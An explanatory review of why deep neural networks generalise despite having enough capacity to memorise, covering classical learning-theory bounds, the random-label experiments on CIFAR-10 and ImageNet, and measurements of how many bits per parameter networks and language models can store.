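# What is known and not known about the capacity of neural networks and why they generalise

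## What generalisation means and what classical theory promised

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on new examples that come from the same source as the training data. A spam filter generalises if it sorts tomorrow's email about as well as it sorted the messages in its training set. Deep neural networks, the models behind current image recognisers and chatbots, generalise well on many tasks, even when they are large enough to memorise their training data. Researchers have not settled why. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation is coming but concede that no unified framework yet accounts for the networks' performance.

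Statistical learning theory, an older body of mathematics, offered an explanation of generalisation. Soviet mathematicians laid its foundations in the 1960s, and by the 1990s it was a standard part of a machine learning researcher's education, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan recount in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Its central idea is that a model's performance on its training data is a reliable guide to its performance on new data if the model had only limited freedom to fit the training data. This works well for small models, but the error bounds it gives for modern networks, though true, are useless.

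### The learning problem

Supervised learning starts from labelled examples. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 and keep the other 10,000 as a test set. A classifier is any function $h$ from images to labels, and a learning algorithm takes the training set and returns a classifier.

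The theory assumes that every example, during training and afterwards, is drawn independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each classifier $h$ then has a true error $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$, the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw. We can't compute the true error without knowing $\mathcal{D}$, but we can compute the training error $L_S(h)$, the fraction of the training set $S$ that $h$ gets wrong, and the test error, the same fraction on held-out examples. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses "generalization error" to mean the true error, while many later writers use it to mean the gap.

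Good performance needs both a low training error and a small gap. A classifier that guesses at random among the ten CIFAR-10 classes has a gap close to zero, because it is wrong about 90% of the time on training images and new images alike. The guarantees below also depend on the assumption of one fixed distribution. If the photographs in use come from different cameras or places than the training set did, they are not draws from $\mathcal{D}$, and none of the guarantees covers them.

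A neural network is one way to build a classifier. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, define it as a graph of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. The most common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max\{0, z\}$, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's adjustable parameters. The architecture fixes how the units are connected. Each setting of the parameters then gives one function, and the set of all such functions is the hypothesis class.

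Training searches that class, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss, a numerical measure of error, would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers often add explicit regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout sets randomly chosen unit outputs to zero during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples, such as random crops.

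Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent or the amount of arbitrary data it can fit. It differs from capability, which is what the trained model can do on real tasks. An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, illustrates the difference. They trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition architecture, with 1,649,402 parameters, and a plain fully connected network with 1,735,178. Without data augmentation or weight decay, both labelled every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. On the test images, Inception was right 85.75% of the time and the plain network 52.39%, despite the plain network having slightly more parameters.

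### Why a test set earns trust and a training set does not

Take one classifier, settled before anyone looks at the test set. Its mistakes on $N$ test examples behave like $N$ independent tosses of a biased coin, where the bias is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed fraction can stray:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{test error} - \text{true error}| \ge \epsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

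Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, with $N = 10{,}000$ gives $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. For Inception's 85.75%, the range is roughly 84.4% to 87.1%. The calculation does not depend on the architecture, the number of parameters or the training method, so it holds for any classifier, provided the test images played no part in choosing it. Because of this condition, Grote and colleagues insist that, strictly, a test set can be used only once.

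The training set fails this condition because the algorithm picked the classifier for doing well on it. How far the training error understates the error on new data depends on how much choice the algorithm had. Grote and colleagues compare a straight line with a polynomial of degree five, each fitted to scattered points. Moving one point barely shifts the best line, but it can change the shape of the best polynomial a lot, so the polynomial may fit closely only because it matches accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting.

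### Limiting the hypothesis class

The classical remedy is to prove a guarantee for every function in the class $\mathcal{H}$ at once. A class has uniform convergence if, for a large enough training set and whatever the distribution, there is a high probability that

$$|L_S(h) - L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The guarantee then covers whichever function the algorithm chooses, even though the algorithm chooses after seeing the data. If it returns the function $\hat h$ with the lowest training error, the true error of $\hat h$ is also within $2\epsilon$ of the lowest in the class. Let $h^*$ be the function in the class with the lowest true error. Then $L_{\mathcal{D}}(\hat h) \le L_S(\hat h) + \epsilon \le L_S(h^*) + \epsilon \le L_{\mathcal{D}}(h^*) + 2\epsilon$.

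For a finite class the proof takes two lines, which Zhao (2026) sets out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any single function has a misleading training error. The chance that at least one of $|\mathcal{H}|$ functions misleads is at most the sum of their separate chances, $2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to the tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

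$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} |L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, it stays tight even for large classes. With 50,000 training images, an algorithm can choose among a million classifiers and, at 95% confidence, the training error of its choice will be within 1.3 percentage points of the true error. The number of functions is the only property of the class that enters the formula, so, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a small class of intricate functions has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

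A class can also be so small that even its best function has a high true error, and the model underfits. Classical practice therefore looked for a middle size, or took a large class and added a penalty that grows with complexity, which is the theoretical case for explicit regularisation. The mathematics does not establish whether the class contains a good function, which depends on what the designer knows about the problem.

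### Measuring capacity when the class is infinite

Counting functions doesn't work when parameters are real numbers, because a class can then contain infinitely many functions. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class can label a set of points. A class of binary classifiers *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinite if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points in all eight ways if the points are not on one line, but they cannot separate any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

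A class of binary classifiers has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In the form Zhao gives, the gap for a class of VC dimension $k$ is at most $\sqrt{C(k\ln(N/k) + \ln(1/\delta))/N}$ for some universal constant $C$, so the bound is informative only when $N$ is well above $k$. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate $k$. For example, the classifiers $\mathrm{sign}(\sin(ax))$ have one parameter, $a$, but infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labels on well-chosen points.

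For neural networks, though, the VC dimension does grow with the number of weights. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, showed that the two are closely related in networks whose units output only +1 or −1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their rule is that the number of training examples needed is roughly the number of weights divided by the acceptable error rate. For 90% accuracy this means about ten examples per weight, and they reported that the rule seemed to work fairly well in practice. For ReLU networks with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$, so capacity grows with depth as well as with the number of parameters.

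Baum and Haussler's rule implies that the Inception network would need about 16.5 million images to reach 90% accuracy. It was trained on 50,000, about 330 times fewer, and reached 86% (89% with random cropping). The comparison is rough because the rule concerns two-way classification and a different kind of unit, but adjusting the constants seems unlikely to close such a large gap.

VC dimension also has to allow for the worst possible set of points. Rademacher complexity uses the sample actually in hand. Give each of the $n$ training inputs a random label $\sigma_i$, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and ask how well the best function in the class can match this noise:

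$$\text{Rad}_S(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the function's label for input $i$, either +1 or −1. The maximum picks the best-matching function for each draw of the random labels, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over draws. A class with a single function scores 0, because one fixed function matches coin tosses no better than chance. A class that can produce every labelling of the sample scores 1. Zhao states that the gap is at most twice the complexity plus $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2N}$, where the complexity is a close variant of this one that pairs the random signs with a classifier's mistakes instead of its outputs and averages over training sets. The gap is therefore guaranteed to be small when the score is low. Large networks can fit random labels, which can put their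 score near 1, where the bound guarantees nothing.

Uniform stability is a property of the learning algorithm rather than of the class of models it searches. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition, an algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if deleting any one example from any training set changes the resulting model's loss at any point by at most $\beta$. When $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, no single example has much influence, and the generalisation gap is small. They focused on the algorithm because it may never explore most of its class. The nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a point by a vote among the closest training examples, searches a class of infinite VC dimension but still generalises, because each example affects only its own neighbourhood.

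Regularisation can make training more stable. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and changes at a rate of at most $L$, adding a weight penalty of strength $\alpha$ makes the bowl steeper, and replacing one example then shifts the loss by an amount of order $L^2/(\alpha N)$. For convex losses, SGD is stable even without a penalty if it takes few, small steps. This is an example of implicit regularisation, a preference that comes from the training procedure itself. Neither theorem applies directly to deep networks, because their loss surfaces are not convex.

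### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that even a cleverer algorithm could not do without restricting the class. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. If you have tried six kinds, there are four possible combinations of tasty and not tasty for the other two. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. Averaged over the four cases, every algorithm has an error of one half, including one designed to predict the opposite of every pattern in the data.

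The average treats all four cases as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The objection does not apply to a version without averaging. For every algorithm that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some classifier makes no mistakes, yet the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a classifier with an error of one eighth or more. Hirata (2025) published a computer-checked proof of the textbook theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

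So no algorithm learns well from data alone in every possible world. One that succeeds in ours must have an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that even when scientists choose between methods by their results on held-out data, the choice must correspond to some bias about which target functions are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that most standard methods take a hypothesis class as input as well as data, and that the theory shows they do well relative to that class. This seems right for the classical setting, where a person picks the class and can defend the choice. It helps less with a deep network, whose class is so broad that most of the bias that matters must come from somewhere else.

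### Two calculations for one network

The finite-class bound applies to Inception because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. At 32 bits each, its 1,649,402 parameters have $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ possible settings, so the class contains at most that many functions.

| | Test-set calculation | Finite-class calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 test images | 50,000 training images |
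| Functions covered | one, settled beforehand | every setting of the parameters |
| Logarithmic term | 3.7 | about 36.6 million |
| Limit at 95% confidence | 0.014 | 19.1 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 19 on the gap is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible gap. Even with one bit per parameter instead of 32, the limit would be 3.4, which is still vacuous. With 32 bits, lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 1.8 billion training images.

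The test-set figure shows that this network generalises. The finite-class figure was meant to explain why, before anyone used the test set. Its failure does not contradict the theory, because a vacuous bound is compatible with both a gap of zero and a gap of 0.9. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, limited capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds under every distribution, but a model can do well on particular distributions without such a guarantee.

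Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the problem comes from treating the class as a hard boundary, and that long-standing tools already handle the case. He proposes using a flexible class with a soft preference for simpler solutions. In the bounds he uses, one assigns each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces the $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ that comes from counting functions. The bound is then tight for functions with a large weight, however many others the class contains. For 50,000 images, it falls below 1 once the weight exceeds roughly $2^{-144{,}000}$, which corresponds to describing the trained network in about 18 kilobytes instead of the 6.6 megabytes its parameters occupy. Researchers have obtained informative bounds for some networks with this approach. The theorem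 does not establish whether SGD, on real data, tends to find functions that a sensible choice of weights would have favoured.

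## The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on photographs with random labels, so there was no connection between image and label to learn. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly. This result shows that better proofs cannot fix many kinds of classical bound that are vacuous for large networks.

### The design and the results

The experiment adapts the randomisation test from statistics, in which a researcher destroys the pattern in a data set and runs the same analysis again. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on six versions of CIFAR-10:

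- True labels: the original data.
- Partly corrupted labels: with probability $p$, a class chosen at random replaces an image's label.
- Random labels: a class chosen at random replaces every label.
- Shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every training and test image.
- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image.
- Gaussian noise: random pixel values with the same mean and variance as the real images.

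A photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and it kept that label throughout training. The learning rate and the other settings (hyperparameters) were the same as for true labels, with weight decay, dropout and data augmentation switched off. The table gives the results in per cent. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

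| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Guessing gives 10%. For Inception, changing nothing but the labels raised the generalisation gap from about 14 percentage points to 90.

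The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception V3, a larger version of the network, fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%, about what guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and they think some tuning would probably have let the network fit all of them.

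Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly. The networks also fitted the images made of noise, and started to do so sooner than they did for real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of cats do, so it is easier to give them different labels.

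With partly corrupted labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of noise, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. So at moderate noise levels, a network can learn the real pattern and memorise the exceptions. Quite a lot of signal survives this kind of corruption. Even if random labels replace 80% of the originals, 28% of the images still have the right label, because some replacements are correct by chance, while each of the nine wrong classes gets only 8%.

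### Training without regularisers

If explicit regularisation were the main reason that large networks generalise, removing it should make them generalise badly, and applying it should prevent them from fitting random labels.

Removing random cropping and weight decay lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing augmentation, dropout and weight decay lowered it from 77.84% to 59.80%, and with augmentation alone it was 72.95%. Regularisation helps, but the network still generalised without it, since it classified about 60% of test images correctly among 1,000 classes. Architecture made a bigger difference than regularisation on CIFAR-10, where Inception scored 33 points higher than the larger fully connected network.

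Regularisation did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception and the larger fully connected network fitted all the random labels, but AlexNet failed to converge. With random cropping, Inception still reached 99.93% training accuracy after it was trained for longer.

These tests mostly used each regulariser at its default strength. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tried a range of strengths and found that dropout could greatly slow the fitting of random labels while hardly changing accuracy on real data. So regularisers can selectively hinder memorisation, even though networks generalise without them.

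Zhang and colleagues also tested whether batch normalisation and early stopping improve generalisation. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 4 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment could have raised accuracy on ImageNet without regularisation from 59.80% to 63.16%, but it did not help on CIFAR-10.

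### A proof that small networks can fit any labels

The experiment shows that SGD can find parameters that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that such parameters exist in a surprisingly small network. For any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any $n$ target values, there is a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights that outputs the right target at every point. The network computes

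$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{a \cdot z - b_j,\, 0\}.$$

The vector $a$ contains $d$ weights, and there are $n$ biases $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$. Every unit uses the same $a$, so the network projects each input $z$ onto a line and then uses only the input's position on that line.

To prove the theorem, choose $a$ so that the projections $x_i = a \cdot z_i$ are all different. This is possible because two distinct points have the same projection only when $a$ is perpendicular to the line through them, and there are only finitely many pairs to avoid. Number the points from left to right and place one bias just before each of them, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. Unit $j$ then outputs zero for every point before the $j$-th and a positive number from the $j$-th onwards. The condition that the network fits point $i$ becomes

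$$y_i = w_1(x_i - b_1) + w_2(x_i - b_2) + \dots + w_i(x_i - b_i).$$

The first equation contains only $w_1$, and each later equation adds one new weight. The new weight's coefficient, $x_i - b_i$, is never zero, so we can solve the equations in order for any targets.

Take three points with projections 1, 2 and 3, biases 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, 0 and 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
0.5\,w_1 &= 1 &&\Rightarrow\; w_1 = 2\\
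1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 &= 0 &&\Rightarrow\; w_2 = -6\\
2.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_3 &= 1 &&\Rightarrow\; w_3 = 10
\end{aligned}$$

The network fits all three labels, but its outputs at other points are erratic. It gives −2 for a new point with projection 2.5 and 7 for one with projection 4. The proof concerns only what a network can fit, and the network it constructs would predict poorly on new data.

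For the CIFAR-10 training set, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in Inception. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, later showed that deeper networks can memorise $n$ points with only about $\sqrt{n}$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, if the points are not too close together. However, each weight must then be stored with many more bits.

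### What the experiment rules out

Suppose a theorem guarantees that, whatever the distribution, Inception trained by SGD on 50,000 examples will almost certainly have a generalisation gap of at most $B$. Photographs with random labels are also independent draws from a fixed distribution, and on that distribution the gap is about 0.9. So $B$ must be at least 0.9 however the theorem is proved, and the same $B$ applies to true labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of Zhang and colleagues' paper in *Communications of the ACM*, states more generally that a measure with the same value for natural and randomised data cannot explain why only one of them allows generalisation.

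The VC dimension cannot explain why a network generalises when trained on true labels but not on random ones, because it depends only on the hypothesis class, which is the same in both cases. Rademacher complexity also depends on the training images, but not on their labels, so it too has the same value in both cases. If a network could fit only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings, a random labelling would almost never be among them. Fitting one therefore suggests that the network can fit more than a tiny fraction, though it does not prove that the network can fit them all.

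Uniform stability also fails to explain why neural networks generalise, because its definition covers every possible training set, including randomly labelled ones. If we delete one randomly labelled image and train again, the new network has only about a 10% chance of giving that image its old label. The loss on that image therefore changes a lot, so the training algorithm is not uniformly stable.

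Deep networks are also easy to train on random labels, so whatever makes them easy to train cannot by itself explain why they generalise.

The random-label experiment does not rule out explanations that take the labels into account. A bound can use a property of the trained network, such as the size of its weights or the length of its shortest description, which may differ between true and random labels. For this reason, Wilson denies that generalisation needed rethinking. The experiment can also test such explanations, since a good measure should be worse for a network trained on random labels.

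A generalisation bound can also be informative if most of the network is trained without labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, studied classifiers that first learn a representation of the images without labels and then use the labels only to fit a simple classifier on top. Under mild assumptions about how training responds to noise, they obtained a bound that holds however complex the representation is, and it was informative for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

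Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, divide the remaining puzzle about ordinary training into two questions: which property of a data set controls the gap between training and test performance, and why gradient descent doesn't memorise real data when it can. They propose that the answer to both is how closely the gradients of different training examples align.

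Their toy case is a linear model with six input features and four training examples, whose labels are 1 or −1. Each example has a private feature that no other example has. In the "real" data, all examples also share a sixth feature that always matches the label. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the shared weight four times as fast as the private weights, because all four examples contribute to its gradient. The model fits the data when the shared weight reaches 0.8 and the private weights reach 0.2. For a new example whose private feature was not in the training data, the model then predicts 0.8 times the label, so the sign is correct. When the same model is trained with the same algorithm on the "random" data, where the sixth feature is always zero, the private weights all go to 1 and the prediction for a new example is 0.

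This is a convincing account of how one learner can both generalise and memorise. Chatterjee and Zielinski also measured the agreement between examples in several vision networks and found that it differed greatly between real and random data. But the account doesn't predict how strong the agreement will be from the data and architecture alone, which is most of what a theory of generalisation would need to do.

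### How networks fit noise

If networks learn shared patterns faster than isolated facts, then a network trained on partly corrupted labels should learn the patterns before the errors. Arpit and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images with true labels peaked while accuracy on the corrupted training set was still low, then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. As it did so, the learned function also became more complex, in that a tiny change to the pixels altered the predicted class for many more images.

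More recent measurements also show networks learning the correct labels before memorising the wrong ones. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks gave the true class for 96% of the mislabelled training images after five passes through the data when 20% of labels were corrupt, and for 83% when 80% were. Memorisation began only around the tenth to twelfth pass, after test accuracy had peaked. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that on arithmetic tasks, networks trained with several different optimisers fitted the noisy labels slightly earlier than the clean ones. This may be because each noisy example can change the parameters more than a clean one when every update uses the whole training set.

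The hidden layers of a network that has memorised wrong labels can still contain information about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST with 80% of the labels replaced at random, and it classified only 34% of test images correctly. They grouped the activations of a hidden layer by the corrupted training labels, fitted a flat subspace to each group, and assigned each test image to the subspace at the smallest angle. On the later layers, this classifier was right more than 80% of the time without using any true labels. It can work because the true class is the most common in each group.

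When every label was random, Ketha and Ramaswamy's method succeeded only if they built the subspaces from the true labels. It then reached 95% accuracy on MNIST. This is weaker evidence about the network, because the added classifier uses the true labels and MNIST digits are easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues got an error of only 1.2% on MNIST with a kernel method that compares raw pixels.

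Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) compared trained networks with untrained ones in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. They then classified each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar internal representations, using those images' true labels. The untrained network scored 40.6%. Training on random labels lowered the score to 12.4%, but adding data augmentation raised it to 76.2%, even though the network still fitted every random label.

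Their explanation is that augmentation produces so many versions of the images that the network does not have the capacity to memorise each one separately. All versions of one photograph have the same random label, so treating them alike takes less capacity. The network can do this with features that cropping and colour changes don't affect, and such features are also useful for recognising objects. Only the last layers memorised the labels. In a control experiment, every version had its own random label, and with enough versions the networks could not fit the data in the available training time.

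Even without augmentation, networks trained on random labels learn something about the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed that the first layer's weights line up with the principal components of the data, the directions in which the images vary most. Starting from such a network often sped up later training on new images, with real or random labels, but in some settings slowed it.

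Networks that memorise the same random labels do not learn a common rule for new images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting parameters. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. When networks were trained on the true labels, their disagreement on unseen images stayed low. If memorising networks copied the label of the nearest training image under some shared measure of distance, they would have agreed on unseen images too.

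Attri and Guth also found that a network needs to see each image fewer times when it has more images to memorise. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy closely followed $a + b/n$ for $n$ images. With random labels and a fixed batch size, this gives about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. The total number of image presentations is therefore $an + b$, or about 35 for each image plus a fixed 75,000. This may mean that the images share an early phase of training and then each need the same number of further presentations. Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism, and they ran each setting only once.

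Networks trained on correct labels also memorise individual images. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave each ImageNet photograph an extra label chosen at random from 100,000 possibilities, and trained a single added layer to predict it from the network's final internal representation. The rest of the network learned only from the true labels. The added layer predicted about 70% of the random labels but failed when the network was untrained, so training on the true labels had made the images individually recognisable.

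Becker and colleagues then penalised the network for making this prediction possible. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, on ImageNet, but fell on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes. They suggest that memorising single examples helps when a class has too few images to show what its members have in common. Consistent with this, the penalty stopped helping on ImageNet when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

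## How much a network can represent and store

The networks in the random-label experiment fitted almost every label, so the experiment did not find the limit of what a network can store. A random choice among ten classes carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so the 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of Inception's parameters. Later experiments, mostly on language models, added random data until the model could hold no more, and found limits between about half a bit and four bits per parameter. Theorems about what networks can represent allow much more, but they concern the best possible parameter settings, which training may never reach.

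### Counting memorised bits

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers. A transformer's attention layers let each position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, and its feedforward layers then process each position separately.

A model can reproduce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because the sentence may be easy to predict. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by training models on random tokens. They drew each token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so nothing a model learns from one sequence helps it predict another, and any success on the training sequences must come from memory.

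They measured memory by compression. Arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to store a sequence $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. Without any memory of the data, a token takes 11 bits on average, because $2{,}048 = 2^{11}$, and a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. The number of memorised bits is the total saving:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(704 + \log_2 p(x_i)\big).$$

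For example, if a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits to store, so the model has memorised 640 bits. The model's capacity is the largest total it memorises from a data set of any size.

Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with up to 20 million parameters, for a million steps each. The models memorised small data sets completely, but the amount they memorised levelled off as the data grew. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits (3.65 per parameter), equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter, with a range of 2.86 to 3.94. These models used 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not store data. All these figures are lower limits on what the architecture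 could hold, because gradient descent may miss better solutions.

### When the data exceed capacity

With real text, a model can also save bits by learning English. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference model trained on far more text, and counted only the bits it saved beyond the reference model's savings. As the training set grew, the loss on new text rose until the data roughly matched the model's capacity, then fell rapidly, which is a form of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation.

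The explanation is plausible for these models, but a network can generalise without running out of capacity. Inception generalised on CIFAR-10 with true labels, although it could have memorised them all. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports that some small transformers trained on division modulo a prime also learned the rule straight away, even though they had more than enough capacity to store the training answers.

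Song and Ye explain this by the relative speed of memorising and learning the rule. Memorising random labels took roughly $12\,e^{11.1f}$ passes, where $f$ is the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels take up. That is about 37 passes when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. If a model can learn the rule in fewer passes than it would need to memorise the answers, it tends to generalise without memorising first.

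Large language models train on much more text than they could store. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold one bit for every 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues found that, given enough training text without duplicates, their models completed training passages no more often than new ones. Models can memorise duplicated text, however. Commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book, as Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) note in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*.

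### Why the measurements differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead of random tokens. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. These attributes carry 47.6 bits per person. Identifying the million names in use among 160 million possible ones adds about 7.3 bits per name, for a total of about 55 million bits. They subtracted the trained model's remaining uncertainty about names and attributes from this total, ignoring the rest of the wording. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100.

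Several groups followed up in 2026. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng) repeated the random-token measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues) searched for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of random facts without error. Song and Ye measured capacity with random labels, and Nguyen and colleagues used strings of 100 random bits.

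| Experiment | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | any compression of random tokens | 3.5 (16-bit), 3.8 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | any compression of random tokens | 3.0 after 16,000 steps, 3.95 after 256,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | compression of names and attributes | 1 after 100 exposures, 2 after 1,000 |
| Basareh and colleagues | facts in a perfectly learned set | 2.0 to 2.2 (1,560 facts or more) |
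| Song and Ye | compression of random labels | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | strings recalled with 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

Training time accounts for part of the spread. At capacity, Morris and colleagues' 6.86-million-parameter model had trained on each sequence about 57,000 times. Nguyen and colleagues made some strings much more common than others, and their 12-layer models trained on the rarest only about 40 times.

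The counting rules also differ. Nguyen and colleagues give no credit for a partly learned string, while Morris and colleagues count every fraction of a bit. The length of each item may matter too. A label in Song and Ye's experiment carries only about 7 bits, compared with 704 for a random-token sequence, and the model has to recognise the input before it can produce either.

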